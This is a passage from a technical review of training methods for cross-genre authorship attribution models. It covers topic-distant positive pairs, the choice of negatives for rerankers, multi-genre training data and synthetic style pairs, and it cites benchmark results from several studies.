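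### An example with three authors

Suppose the training data contain three authors with three documents each. The similarities here are invented.

| Author | Documents | SBERT similarities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Tomatoes, roses, income tax | Tomatoes and roses 0.62; tomatoes and tax 0.08; roses and tax 0.11 | Keep tomatoes and tax |
| Ben | Lawns, jazz, opera | Lawns and jazz 0.07; lawns and opera 0.05; jazz and opera 0.55 | Keep lawns and opera |
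| Cleo | Three chess openings | Lowest similarity 0.48 | Drop the author |

The tomato and lawn texts are both about gardening, so an untrained network will probably give them similar vectors. They form the center of a cluster, and the tax and opera texts join the same batch because of who wrote them.

Suppose the model still matches mainly by topic. It gives the two gardening texts a score of 0.6 and every other pair 0.1. The temperature is 0.1. When the tomato text is the query, Ada's tax text is the positive, but Ben's lawn text gets nearly all the total. The positive's share is 0.7% and the loss is 5.0. When the tax text is the query, all three candidates score the same, so the positive's share is one third and the loss is 1.1. Ben's two texts give the same results when they are the queries.

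Random selection could instead have paired Ada's text on tomatoes with the one on roses, and Ben's text on jazz with the one on opera. If texts on related subjects score 0.6 and the others 0.1, every positive gets 98.7% of the total and the loss is only 0.013, so the same model would seem to have almost nothing left to learn.

Ada's two queries also discourage different mistakes. The difficult negative for the tomato text resembles the query, while the difficult negative for the tax text, the lawn text, resembles the positive. A model could learn to reject anything that resembles the query, but this would not help it choose among the tomato, lawn and opera texts as a match for the tax text, since none of them resembles it. Agarwal and colleagues later found that rerankers can learn this rule when all their negatives resemble the query.

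### What hard positives and hard negatives contribute

Fincke and Boschee trained models on eight sources with each combination of random and selected pairs. They tested the models on HRS1, whose authors and sources did not appear in the training data. The scores are Success@8, averaged over several sets of queries and two training runs.

| Positives | Negatives | Same-genre | Cross-genre |
|---|---|---|---|
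| Random | Random | 57.0% | 22.5% |
| Hard | Random | 56.1% | 28.9% |
| Random | Hard | 71.3% | 31.1% |
| Hard | Hard | 66.4% | 36.7% |

Both kinds of selection helped when the genre changed, and their effects were nearly additive. Hard positives alone raised the cross-genre score by 6.4 points, hard negatives alone by 8.6, and the two together by 14.2.

When the query and needle came from the same genre, hard negatives raised the score by 14.3 points with random positives and by 10.3 with hard positives. Hard positives lowered it by about one point with random negatives and by about five with hard negatives. An analyst who expects to compare texts of the same genre would do better training on random positives and hard negatives.

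When the needles were in the query's own genre, SADIRI scored 66.4%, more than nine points above the model trained on random pairs. This helps rule out the explanation that its cross-genre gain came mainly from learning to reject texts that resemble the query, since that should have made it worse at this task.

Hard negatives improved the cross-genre score for every query genre when training also included hard positives. Hard positives helped less consistently. When added to hard negatives, they raised the score for queries from literature forums from 32.8% to 43.4%, but the score for science and technology forums fell from 37.5% to 36.8%. The science and technology test had only 52 authors, so that small drop could easily be chance. The gain from hard negatives was much smaller when all the training texts came from Reddit.

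Removing easy negatives in another way gave a similar benefit. *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* compared ordinary batches with single-language batches, which stop a model from using language to tell authors apart. Single-language batches raised recall at 8 from 49.8% to 56.0% for the non-English languages used in training and from 32.8% to 39.2% for new languages. On English texts, the score rose from 15.5% to 17.8% for new sources but fell slightly, from 20.5% to 19.9%, for familiar ones. These batches do not control topic, but they also improve training by changing only which texts appear together.

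### What distant pairs cost

The limit of 0.2 cuts the number of training authors by about half, from 413,169 to 201,673. Switching from random to hard positives therefore changes the amount of data as well as the kind of pair. Fincke and Boschee tried other limits, always with hard negatives, and the results help separate the two effects.

| Highest similarity allowed | Training authors | Same-genre | Cross-genre |
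|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 129,725 | 64.9% | 37.5% |
| 0.2 | 201,673 | 66.4% | 36.7% |
| 0.4 | 311,563 | 69.8% | 35.4% |
| 0.6 | 368,431 | 68.8% | 32.3% |
| 0.9 | 401,985 | 65.0% | 33.7% |
| Random pairs, no limit | 413,169 | 71.3% | 31.1% |

A limit of 0.9 keeps 97% of the authors but still uses the two least similar documents by each. Compared with random pairs, it lowered the same-genre score by 6.3 points and raised the cross-genre score by 2.6. Because the limit removes so few authors, most of the drop in the same-genre score comes from the choice of documents.

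Tightening the limit from 0.9 to 0.2 then removed half the authors, yet the cross-genre score rose by another three points and the same-genre score by 1.4. Authors whose documents are all on similar subjects seem to have hurt cross-genre training more than they helped it. However, the scores do not change smoothly from one limit to the next, so differences of a point or two may mean little.

Fincke and Boschee chose a limit of 0.2 as a compromise. A limit of 0.4 would have raised the same-genre score by 3.4 points and lowered the cross-genre score by 1.3, which could suit an analyst who often has texts from the same genre.

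Same-genre performance probably drops somewhat because training excludes pairs of texts by one author on the same subject. Excluding them removes evidence of style, such as a consistent preference for one technical term over its synonym, along with names and facts that only reveal the subject. The same-genre scores do not show how much of the drop comes from losing stylistic evidence and how much from losing the topical shortcut, which helped on ordinary tests.

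### How well similarity stands in for topic

SBERT similarity only approximates shared topic. Icard and colleagues found that general text embeddings also respond to style, though less strongly. The least similar pair may therefore include a text that the author wrote in an unusual style. If so, the model could learn to ignore some of the author's steadier habits along with the topic.

SBERT similarity also does not identify genre, and Fincke and Boschee acknowledge that they cannot directly select for a difference in genre. Each of their training authors appears in only one source, so both texts in a pair come from the same source, though they generally differ in topic. For SADIRI to work across genres, what it learned from those pairs has to carry over to larger changes.

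Choosing the most extreme pair also favours authors with many documents. An author with two documents has one pair, while an author with ten has 45. If every pair had an independent 5% chance of meeting the limit, the first author would qualify 5% of the time and the second 90%. Real pairs are not independent, but prolific and versatile authors still have an advantage. The chosen document might also be unrepresentative, for example if it consists largely of quotations.

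The training data may make this worse. In the version Agarwal and colleagues used, 48% of the selected authors come from a news collection and 17% from a collection of books, but only 346 of the 197,559 come from medical journals. Fincke and Boschee had divided the books into separate documents, so a "distant" pair could be a battle and a wedding from the same novel. They differ in subject but may share characters, a narrator and an editor.

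Hard negatives carry a different risk. If somebody writes under two names, a model that recognises the person's style will place the two accounts close together, and training will then push them apart. Kulumba and colleagues regard occasional mislabelled negatives in their academic data as mild noise. Such negatives could be more common in SADIRI, because it selects the authors that are hardest for the model to distinguish.

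Fincke and Boschee tested only English documents of at least 350 words. Agarwal and colleagues later ran SADIRI on the shorter documents of HRS2, where it scored 34.0% compared with LUAR's 18.2%. This suggests that the method also works on shorter texts. However, SADIRI is a larger network and processes more of each document than LUAR, so the difference cannot be attributed to pair selection alone.

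## Why does the usual way of training search rerankers fail here?

SADIRI, which was trained on topically distant positives, has only a retriever, but its successor, SADIRI-v2, adds a reranker. When Agarwal and colleagues trained this reranker on negatives close to the query, as search developers usually do, the full system did worse than the retriever alone. They call common search training strategies "fundamentally misaligned" with cross-genre attribution. The phrase comes from their 2025 paper, although Wang's survey credits it to Fincke and Boschee's 2024 paper.

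### How search developers choose negatives

A search reranker only has to judge documents that a retriever has already ranked highly. Gao, Dai and Callan therefore train it on the same kind of document in *Rethink Training of BERT Rerankers in Multi-Stage Retrieval Pipeline* (2021). They run the retriever on each training query and sample negatives from the non-relevant documents in its top 100 results. These negatives tend to share misleading features with the relevant document, so the reranker has to learn what distinguishes the relevant one.

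The retriever that supplies the training negatives can greatly affect a reranker's performance. Gao and colleagues tested their rerankers on MS MARCO, a collection of 3 million documents, and scored them by mean reciprocal rank multiplied by 100. One reranker, trained to give a yes-or-no answer for each pair, scored 40.8 when its training negatives came from the retriever used in the test and 29.0 when they came from BM25, a weaker retriever. With a contrastive loss, which SADIRI-v2 also uses, the scores were 43.4 and 40.8, respectively.

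The usual training method suits search because relevant documents, like the negatives, are usually close to the query. Suppose 95% of positives and 90% of negatives share the query's topic. The likelihood ratio for a shared topic is then 1.06, so topic barely helps distinguish positives from negatives, and the reranker has to use other evidence.

### A topical shortcut in reverse

SADIRI-v2 breaks that balance in its training pairs because it keeps SADIRI's limit of 0.2 on the similarity between an author's two documents. One of the two, chosen at random, is the query and the other is the positive. If all the negatives are close to the query, a model can find the positive by picking the text least similar to the query.

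In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, a shared topic counted 40 to 1 in favour of a match. If the texts instead share a topic in 2% of positive pairs and 90% of negative pairs, a shared topic counts 45 to 1 against a match, and a different topic counts about 10 to 1 in favour.

A reranker can satisfy the training loss without comparing style at all. Suppose it gives a score of 0 to every text close to the query in topic and a score of 5 to every other text. Agarwal and colleagues used 12 negatives per query and a temperature of 1. If all 12 negatives are close to the query and the positive is not, the positive gets 93% of the softmax probability and the loss is only 0.08. They call this rule an "anti-topic heuristic". The model still relies on subject matter, but it treats similarity as evidence against a match.

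On the HIATUS tests, where the needle always comes from a different genre than the query, the rule can eliminate some wrong candidates but can't identify the right author among the rest. In the curtain tie-back example, it would correctly reject the rug instructions but could not choose between the two news reports. If the reranker's scores keep rising as candidates become less like the query, it will put the least similar candidates first, whoever wrote them. The reranker also replaces the retriever's order, which already reflected some evidence of authorship.

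The retriever has some protection because training uses each of an author's two documents as the query in turn, as in the example of Ada and Ben. The reranker has none because its negatives are all close to the one document chosen as the query.

Agarwal and colleagues infer the heuristic from how they built the training data and from the drop in scores. Comparing the reranker's scores with each candidate's similarity to the query would test this more directly. Another test would keep the negatives that are close to the query but use a random text by the query's author as the positive. If distant positives cause the problem, this change should remove much of the damage.

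### Three kinds of negatives

The remedy is to draw the 12 negatives equally from three groups, using SBERT to measure similarity:

- Four are close to the query. If the query is Ada's text on tomatoes, these might be other people's texts on gardening.
- Four are close to the positive. If the positive is Ada's text on income tax, these might be other people's texts on pensions or inheritance.
- Four are random, and might be about chess or opera.

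Most of the negatives now differ from the query in topic, like the positive. Suppose topic agrees with the query in 90% of the first group of negatives and 2% of the other two, or about 31% of all negatives. A different topic then favours a match by only 1.4 to 1, instead of 10 to 1. With the reranker that gives scores of 0 and 5, eight negatives would typically score as high as the positive. The positive's share would fall to 11% and the loss would rise to 2.2, not much better than the 2.6 expected from guessing.

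In this example, a shared topic would still count 16 to 1 against a match. The mixture makes the shortcut much less useful but doesn't remove it, so the reranker might still score a needle too low when it shares the query's topic. The HIATUS tests can't detect this problem because their needles always differ from the query in both genre and topic. An analyst comparing two emails about the same dispute would need to test the reranker separately on pairs that share a topic.

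### What each kind contributes

Agarwal and colleagues trained one reranker on each combination of the three groups, always with 12 negatives per query. Each reranker reordered the same top 100 candidates from their best retriever. MRR is the mean reciprocal rank multiplied by 100, and a query scores zero if no needle is in the top 20.

| Negatives used to train the reranker | HRS1, Success@8 | HRS2, Success@8 | HRS1, MRR | HRS2, MRR |
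|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranker | 42.1% | 59.9% | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Near the query | 34.8% | 58.8% | 17.7 | 30.6 |
| Near the positive | 44.1% | 66.7% | 27.6 | 54.2 |
| Random | 40.2% | 66.4% | 26.9 | 49.1 |
| Random and near the query | 47.0% | 66.7% | 30.8 | 51.6 |
| Random and near the positive | 44.0% | 67.4% | 27.7 | 50.9 |
| Near the query and near the positive | 46.6% | 68.0% | 30.6 | 53.5 |
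| All three | 48.3% | 68.4% | 31.1 | 53.1 |

Training only on negatives near the query gave the worst result in every column. On HRS2, Success@8 fell by one point, but MRR fell by a third, because the reranker often kept a needle in the top eight but moved it further down the list. An analyst who reads all eight documents would hardly notice the difference, but one who reads only the first would be much worse off.

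Query-near negatives still help when mixed with other negatives. Adding them to random negatives raised Success@8 on HRS1 from 40.2% to 47.0%, and adding them to positive-near negatives raised it from 44.1% to 46.6%. They keep the reranker from accepting a different author's text because it shares the query's subject, while the other negatives keep it from accepting a text merely because its subject is different.

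The evidence for using all three groups is weaker. The full mixture has the highest Success@8 on both collections, but it leads random and query-near negatives on HRS1 by only 1.3 points, or about six of the 464 queries. On HRS2, it leads the mixture of query-near and positive-near negatives by 0.4 points, or about one of the 297 queries. Positive-near negatives alone have the highest MRR on HRS2, 54.2 against 53.1 for the full mixture. Agarwal and colleagues give no margins of error, so these small differences do not establish which mixture is best. It is much clearer that query-near negatives alone fail, at least on HRS1.

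Random negatives alone also lowered Success@8 on HRS1, from 42.1% to 40.2%, although they raised MRR. They may have introduced a different shortcut. Both texts in a matching training pair come from the same source, such as a news collection or Reddit. Given the number of authors from each source, a random negative would come from the query's source only about 29% of the time. A reranker could therefore treat a shared source as evidence for a match, which would cause errors when an author changes genre. Negatives chosen for similarity to either text in the pair probably share its source more often, which would make a shared source weaker evidence.

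The best reranker, trained with all three kinds of negatives, could still improve considerably. The retriever's top 100 includes the needle for 84.9% of HRS1 queries and 84.2% of HRS2 queries, which limits how well any reranker can do. For 37% of HRS1 queries and 16% of HRS2 queries, the needle is among those 100 candidates but the best reranker places it outside the top eight.

### How close the experiment is to search practice

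Agarwal and colleagues selected query-near negatives by SBERT similarity, whereas the standard recipe takes them from the retriever's own top results. SADIRI-v2's retriever has learned to disregard topic, so its top-ranked documents by other authors may resemble the query in style but differ in topic. Such negatives would not necessarily teach a reranker to reject the query's topic, and might be ideal for training it. The experiment therefore shows that topically close negatives are a poor match for topically distant positives, but not that a reranker would fail with negatives from an authorship retriever.

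Agarwal and colleagues point out that search queries are often short and unlike the documents, so negatives are usually chosen without regard to how close they are to the positive. But some methods do take the positive into account. PassageBM25, described by Wischounig and colleagues, looks for negatives that share words with the positive passage. TriSampler selects negatives about as far from the query as the positive is, while keeping them distinct from the positive.

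Matching the distances would also remove the reversed shortcut, because closeness to the query would no longer separate positives from negatives. TriSampler matches them for a different reason, to keep the training gradients similar in size. SADIRI-v2 uses negatives that are close to the positive, and TriSampler's other condition would exclude some of them.

In search, texts close to the positive are risky negatives because they may be relevant documents that nobody has labelled. Wischounig and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of highly ranked unlabelled passages are relevant. Author labels are usually safer. Another person's text on income tax is a correct negative for Ada's text on tomatoes, however closely it resembles her own tax article. The main exception is when one person writes under several names.

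### Later work on authorship rerankers

Two studies from 2026 are relevant to the problem, but neither repeats the comparison of negatives. Kirby trained five networks on the PAN fan fiction, each as a cross-encoder and as a bi-encoder, and the bi-encoder did better every time. With BERT, the cross-encoder reached 78.7% accuracy and the bi-encoder 89.1%. So reading two texts together does not guarantee a better result. However, the cross-encoders learned to classify pairs and had one random negative per document, while the bi-encoders used a contrastive loss with all the other authors in the batch as negatives. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the negatives from that of the loss or the architecture.

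In *OBLIQ-IR*, Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) prompted a 27-billion-parameter language model, without training it, to rerank passages in a search for a particular author's style. One prompt asked the model to rank candidates by relevance, and another named the property to look for. On the development data, both prompts did worse than leaving the retriever's order unchanged. The relevance prompt was the best choice for the three other tasks, which involved political stance, mathematical technique and half-remembered congressional hearings.

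Abdalla and colleagues conclude that language models judge relevance largely by topic. This is the ordinary topical shortcut, and choosing different negatives cannot correct it in a model that is not trained for the task. A developer could make either mistake, by using an untrained reranker that favours texts on the query's topic or by training one that rejects them.

### What remains untested

The computation needed to train rerankers limited the experiments with SADIRI-v2. For each query author, the retriever processes two documents, while the reranker processes 13 pairs, each up to twice as long as a single document. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained their rerankers on only about 20,000 query authors, 10% of those available to the retriever. Each reranker still took about 60 hours to train, compared with 15 hours for the largest retriever on the same number of GPUs.

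Training on more authors might improve the results, but it would not by itself correct a biased choice of negatives, because the same rule would still work on every new pair. A larger training set might also change the ranking of the better mixtures, whose scores are already close.

All the rerankers also started from the same 12-billion-parameter language model, Mistral-Nemo. A different model might be more or less prone to the reversed shortcut, depending on how readily it picks up differences in style. Agarwal and colleagues name BM25 scores and the retriever's own vectors as alternatives to SBERT for measuring closeness. Testing the retriever's vectors would be more informative, because it would match the standard search recipe and because they had already worked better than SBERT for choosing SADIRI's negatives.

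## Must the training data span several genres?

SADIRI and SADIRI-v2 match authors across genres, although neither model learned from pairs in which one person wrote in two genres. Whether cross-genre training is necessary therefore depends on what the term means. Wang finds that researchers use "cross-domain" for several different changes between texts, which accounts for many apparent disagreements. "Cross-genre training" is just as ambiguous and can mean at least three things:

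| Term | What the model trains on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distant-topic pairs | Texts from one genre, with a different subject in each half of a matching pair | One person's forum posts on tomatoes and on income tax |
| Mixed pool | Several genres, with each author in only one of them | One person's two news reports, and another person's two book reviews |
| Genre-crossing pairs | Authors who each write in several genres | One person's news report and tweet |

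If a model works across genres without one of these kinds of training, that kind is not strictly necessary. Measuring how much each kind helps is harder, because changing the variety of the data usually changes the amount as well.

### Distant topics within one genre

Fincke and Boschee trained SADIRI on Reddit alone, on news alone and on all eight of their sources. They also trained their simpler model on random pairs from the same data. These are the average Success@8 scores on HRS1:

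| Training data | SADIRI, cross-genre | Random pairs, cross-genre | SADIRI, same-genre | Random pairs, same-genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 34.1% | 22.3% | 59.3% | 55.4% |
| News only | 28.6% | 22.5% | 55.0% | 50.4% |
| Eight sources | 36.7% | 22.5% | 66.4% | 57.0% |

A mixed pool is clearly not necessary. Trained on Reddit alone, SADIRI scored almost 12 points higher across genres than the random-pair model trained on all eight sources. Distant-topic pairs help a great deal when combined with hard negatives, as in SADIRI, but they are not strictly necessary either, since even a model trained on random pairs from one source scored far above guessing.

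Reddit was the better single source even though the news collection supplied almost four times as many documents. Fincke and Boschee had expected this because Reddit covers more topics. But Reddit users also post stories, advice and reviews, so the site may contain several genres. The news results are therefore a cleaner test of whether training needs more than one genre. Trained on news alone, SADIRI still beat the random-pair model by six points across genres. For queries from board game reviews, which are far from news, it scored 41.5%, compared with 32.2% for the random-pair model.

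An older experiment tried to separate the effect of topic variety from the effect of the amount of text. In *Cross-Topic Authorship Attribution*, Sapkota, Solorio and colleagues (2014) used the corpus of 21 students who wrote in six genres on six topics. Within one genre at a time, they cut each text into five pieces and tested classifiers on a topic missing from the training data. They trained one classifier on four pieces per student from a single topic, and another on one piece per student from each of four topics.

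Training on varied topics gave higher accuracy in all 24 comparisons, which covered six genres and four types of feature. The relative gains ranged from 3.2% to 39.86%, but 22 of the 24 absolute gains were below three percentage points. The smallest gain was from 24.4% to 25.2% on chats, and the largest was from 18.8% to 26.4% on phone interviews. Adding text had a larger effect. When the researchers used every piece on the five remaining topics, the accuracy of character-sequence features on essays rose from 13.3% to 36.7%.

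Even the small gains may not come entirely from the variety of topics. Each student wrote only one text per topic in each genre, so four pieces on a single topic all came from the same text, while pieces on four topics came from four texts. The classifier trained on four topics therefore also saw writing from more occasions for each student. Sapkota and colleagues also did not test a change of genre, so their results support training on varied topics but are not evidence for mixing genres.

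### A pool of many genres

Switching the training data from Reddit to eight sources raised SADIRI's cross-genre score by only 2.6 points and barely changed the random-pair model's score. The eight-source pool had more than seven times as many documents as Reddit, so some of SADIRI's gain could come from the additional text.

Some of the gain also came from news, the only HRS1 genre that Fincke and Boschee count among their training sources. The score for news queries rose from 21.3% to 28.8%. The average for the other four query genres rose by only 0.9 points, and the scores for board game reviews and instructions fell slightly.

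The effect of adding sources depends on the negatives. With distant-topic pairs but randomly filled batches, going from Reddit alone to eight sources lowered the cross-genre score from 31.9% to 28.9%. With hard negatives, the same change raised it from 34.1% to 36.7%.

A likely reason is that the model learned to treat a shared source as evidence for a match, a shortcut that may also have misled the reranker trained on random negatives. In a random batch of 74 authors, about 100 of a query's 146 negatives would come from other sources, and a model could reject them just by telling a news report from a book review. This shortcut is unavailable when training on Reddit alone, and hard negatives make it less useful. Fincke and Boschee did not test this explanation directly, but their results show that adding genres without changing the batches can make a model worse.

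They also cite mixed results for LUAR. Adding Reddit to its training data improved its mean reciprocal rank by a relative 4.5% on Amazon reviews and 12.4% on fan fiction, but adding Amazon reviews or fan fiction instead did not help.

Multilingual training follows a similar pattern. *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* trains a network on documents from more than 4.5 million authors, covering 36 languages and 13 domains. Each author contributed two documents in the same language. On English sources missing from the training data, the network's recall at 8 was about three points higher than an English-only version's, but on familiar English sources it was about one point lower. For languages missing from the training data, the gain was 9.2 points, and it extended to Armenian, whose script none of the training languages use.

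Most of the gain on new English sources seems to depend on the single-language batches, since without them the multilingual network beat the English-only one by less than a point. Varied training data is much more useful once the batches remove an easy clue such as language. The researchers propose extending their batching method to domains in future work.

The multilingual data also added many authors, and all the non-English texts came from Wikipedia, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of variety. But it shows that a network can improve on unfamiliar sources without training on examples of the same author writing in different languages.

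A mixed pool was also enough for SADIRI-v2, for which Agarwal and colleagues again drew on eight genres of web text. A model can therefore work across genres without training on genre-crossing pairs, although such pairs might still improve it.

### When each author has only one domain

A mixed pool can work because each genre contains thousands of authors. A model that has to tell two news writers apart can't do so by recognising that the text is news. If there were only a few authors, each in a different domain, the model could tell them apart by domain alone.

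In *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis*, Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues (2020) created this situation with fan fiction. They chose two authors who had both written in the same two fandoms. In training, each author appeared in only one fandom, with 200 passages of 500 words. One test kept this pairing and the other swapped it, so each author's test passages came from the other's training fandom.

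In a second version, the training data included ten reversed examples per author, which were passages from the other author's usual fandom. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Same pairing, no reversed examples | Swapped, no reversed examples | Same pairing, ten reversed examples | Swapped, ten reversed examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 100% | 44.6% | 100% | 51.5% |
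| Support vector machine | 98.9% | 67.4% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Support vector machine with text distortion | 97.4% | 89.2% | 98.1% | 94.5% |
| Domain-adversarial network | not possible | not possible | 90.8% | 86.9% |

Naive Bayes and the support vector machine are standard classifiers, and here both used counts of three-character sequences. Text distortion is the masking method that hides all but the most frequent words.

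Without reversed examples, "author" and "fandom" are the same label in the training data, so a classifier cannot learn which one to use, however much of that data it has. Text distortion helps because it adds an assumption from outside the data, that common words reveal more about the author than rare ones. Text distortion combined with ten reversed examples cut the loss from swapping to 3.6 points.

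Even with the ten examples, Naive Bayes stayed close to chance. The support vector machine improved by 16.5 points on the swapped test, but Bischoff and colleagues had also increased its main training set from 200 to 600 passages per author, so the examples may not account for the whole gain.

The domain-adversarial network is trained to ignore the fandom when identifying an author. An encoder turns each passage into a vector, from which one classifier predicts the author and another predicts the fandom. The fandom classifier learns in the usual way, but the program reverses the sign of its gradient before passing it back to the encoder. The encoder therefore changes in a way that makes the fandom harder to recognise. This requires at least some authors who write in more than one fandom, because otherwise removing every sign of the fandom would also remove every sign of the author.

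The better of two such networks lost 3.9 points from swapping, about the same as text distortion with reversed examples. However, the network was less accurate than that method on both tests, and its small loss partly reflects a weaker result on the test where the fandom could help.

In another experiment, the training data contained equal amounts of each author's writing in two fandoms, and the test used a third. Naive Bayes reached 91.7% and the ordinary support vector machine reached 92.6%, with no attempt to hide the topic. Balanced training probably helped, but the test was also easier because the new fandom was not associated with the wrong author.

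Every text in these experiments is fan fiction, and fandoms are closer to topics than to genres. The results are most relevant to an analyst with a short list of suspects who each have a usual subject. Even a few texts by a suspect on another subject could be valuable. The experiments do not show how many authors who write on more than one subject a model needs in order to recognise authors who are not in its training data.

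### Training on pairs that cross genres

Kiefer and colleagues built AVShift, a German benchmark that addresses that question more directly. They collected stories, reviews and forum posts by the same people from fanfiktion.de and formed more than 150,000 pairs. To limit shared topics, they built matching pairs from stories in different works, reviews of different stories, and forum posts in different threads. No test author appeared in training.

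The genre experiments used seven training sets. Three sets contained pairs of texts from the same genre, three contained pairs from two different genres, and one mixed all six kinds of pair. The researchers used each set to train a classifier with more than 4,000 hand-defined features and to fine-tune Gemma 4, a general language model with 31 billion parameters. They also tested the multilingual authorship network, adjusting only its cut-off between "same author" and "different author".

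Gemma had the highest macro F1 on all seven tests. Macro F1 averages the F1 for "same author" and "different author", so guessing would score about 0.5. On each of the three cross-genre tests, Gemma did better after training on the mixed set than after training on only the two genres in the test. Its best cross-genre score was 0.77, for a review and a forum post, close to the best score of 0.78 for two forum posts.

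The mixed set did better than the set that paired stories with forum posts, despite having fewer pairs (30,000 compared with 32,580). But it included more people (4,806 compared with 3,258), which could have helped as much as the variety of genres.

Training on the same genre as the test worked best for reviews but not for forum posts. Gemma scored 0.89 on pairs of reviews after training on reviews, and about 0.2 less after training on stories or forum posts. For forum posts, training on either reviews or stories worked better than training on forum posts.

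The advantage of mixed training disappeared when Kiefer and colleagues made every text 500 words long and reduced every dataset to 3,640 pairs. Cross-genre F1 fell to between 0.67 and 0.68 for all three combinations of genres, and Gemma no longer consistently beat the two simpler methods. The researchers mainly blame the smaller training sets. That is plausible, since the mixed set had shrunk to about an eighth of its original size, but they changed text length at the same time. AVShift does not show whether variety helps only when there is enough data to learn from, or whether the original advantage came from something else, such as differences in length.

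Their analysis of individual features suggests why variety could help. They measured the stability of each feature $f$ as

$$
\text{Stability}(f) = 1 - \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}(f)}{\sigma_{\text{between}}(f) + \varepsilon}
$$

where:

- $\sigma_{\text{within}}(f)$ is how much the feature varies within one person's writing across genres;
- $\sigma_{\text{between}}(f)$ is how much it varies between people;
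- $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is a small number that prevents division by zero.

A feature that varies half as much within a person as between people has a stability of about 0.5. A negative value means that changing the genre affects the feature more than changing the author does.

| Change of genre | Average stability | Features with positive stability |
|---|---|---|
| Review and forum post | 0.31 | 85% |
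| Story and forum post | 0.19 | 75% |
| Review and story | −0.06 | 48% |

Kiefer and colleagues write that stories and forum posts are the least stable combination, but in their table the least stable combination is reviews and stories. The table is also more consistent with their discussion of verification, where they rank stories and forum posts second in performance.

Which writing habits stay stable also depends on which two genres are compared. Of the 100 most stable features between reviews and forum posts, 27 are also among the 100 most stable between stories and forum posts. That second list shares only five features with the list for reviews and stories. Many of the least stable features overall are fragments of German past-tense verbs, which storytellers need far more often than reviewers do. A model trained on one pair of genres could therefore learn to rely on habits that change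 between another pair.

Texts can also be harder to match when they were written years apart. The F1 for two reviews fell from 0.90 when the author wrote them less than a year apart to 0.69 when the gap was nine to ten years, and for forum posts it fell from 0.76 to 0.68. If someone wrote stories in one period and reviews in another, part of an apparent genre effect could be due to the time between them. The researchers found no consistent drop for texts from 2023 to 2025, when AI writing tools were widely available, but they did not know which texts had involved AI.

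Their English experiment is stronger evidence that training pairs need not cross genres. It used CrossNews, which contains articles and tweets by the same journalists. When tested on pairs of one article and one tweet, Gemma scored 0.87 after training on such pairs and 0.86 after training only on pairs of tweets, with no authorship training on articles.

Topic may have helped both versions, because most of these journalists write mainly about one subject. Gemma's earlier training also included a great deal of general text, presumably some of it news. Kiefer and colleagues list only their best models for this benchmark, and none of those is a version of Gemma trained only on articles, so training on one genre may not always transfer this well.

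van Leeuwen, Bhulai and van der Mei (2026), in *Cross-domain authorship verification with feature interaction networks*, went to the other extreme and made every training pair cross domains. Their corpus contains emails, text messages, interviews, essays and other texts by 112 people. The network combines RoBERTa vectors with counts of stylistic features, and it learned from 13,400 pairs, half of them by the same author. About 40% of the negatives were hard, and a larger share produced more false matches.

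The network's overall score, an average of several measures, was 0.651, compared with 0.600 for the best system in PAN's 2022 competition. But the two systems were tested on different pairs. Text messages averaged about 600 characters in PAN's test and only 37 in the new one, which also left out PAN's business memos. The network had a lower AUC than the best PAN system for two of the three combinations of domains that both tests included.

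The researchers also left one domain at a time out of training and tested the network on pairs with one text from that domain. AUC ranged from 0.53 for handwritten texts to 0.69 for speech transcripts, so training across several domains did not guarantee success with a new one. Adding same-domain pairs to four of these tests raised AUC by 0.01 to 0.03, which suggests that the network could still compare texts within a domain after training only on cross-domain pairs.

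van Leeuwen and colleagues did not train the same network on same-domain pairs, so they could not measure what the crossing pairs contributed. That would take two training sets with the same people and the same number of pairs, one within domains and one across them, and a test on cross-domain pairs by new authors. Their corpus has an average of 226 texts per person, enough to build both sets for the more common domains.

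## What do other training objectives, scoring rules and larger models add?

Besides selecting pairs of real texts, developers can change what the loss rewards, how the model compares two documents, and which language model they start from. Each of these changes has raised scores on some test, but few of the tests compared the same writer's work across genres.

### Synthetic pairs that differ in style

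Two Reddit users in the same conversation rarely say the same thing, so conversation labels control content only loosely. In *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that match more closely in content. For each of 40 style features, such as active voice, contractions and long words, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences that have the feature, each with a near-exact paraphrase that lacks it or has less of it. Human judges agreed with the intended labels 92% of the time.

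In one training triple for active voice, the starting sentence praises a leather bag and the positive, also in the active voice, is about rising temperatures and tropical diseases. In half of all such triples, the negative is a paraphrase of the starting sentence, which here would be the bag sentence in the passive. A model could get these right by rejecting whatever resembles the starting sentence, the same rule that led to errors in the rerankers. In the other half, the negative is a paraphrase of the positive, so both candidates are about tropical diseases and the model has to tell them apart by grammar.

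The researchers trained one model on these synthetic triples alone. They trained the main model, StyleDistance, on an equal mixture of the triples and the Reddit conversations used to train CISR. On STEL-or-Content, where the right answer matches in style and the wrong one matches in content, the synthetic-only model scored 31%, StyleDistance 29%, CISR 22% and LUAR 3%. Each score is an unweighted average over five contrasts, and guessing would give 50%.

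Patel and colleagues then removed the tested features from the synthetic data, and the score fell from 31% to 22%. When they also removed related features, it fell to 18%, compared with 5% for RoBERTa before any such training. Most of the remaining sensitivity was to formality, where accuracy was still 49%. Accuracy on contractions dropped from 22% to zero when no training pair varied them. The training therefore carries over to broad contrasts but hardly to specific habits, and a list of 40 features may not include the habits that identify a writer.

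Results on real authors support the same conclusion. On the hard verification pairs in *STEB*, where topic cannot help, the model trained only on synthetic examples had an AUC of 0.526, barely above chance, compared with 0.622 for StyleDistance. Synthetic examples seem to work better as a supplement to real authors' texts than as a replacement.

Patel and colleagues also report an average AUC of 0.64 for StyleDistance on four early PAN verification sets, compared with 0.56 for CISR. Almost all of the difference comes from the 2013 set, where CISR scored 0.39, worse than guessing. On the other three sets, StyleDistance averages 0.623 and CISR averages 0.617.

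### Negatives from a frozen content model

Huertas-Tato, Girón-Jiménez and colleagues (2024), in *Isolating authorship from content with semantic embeddings and contrastive learning*, keep the real texts and add artificial negatives. They train a style model alongside a frozen content model, using batches with two texts from each of $N$ authors. The style model's vector for a query should be close to its vector for the same author's other text and far from its vectors for other authors' texts. It should also be far from the artificial negatives, which are the content model's vectors for all $2N$ texts in the batch, including the query itself.

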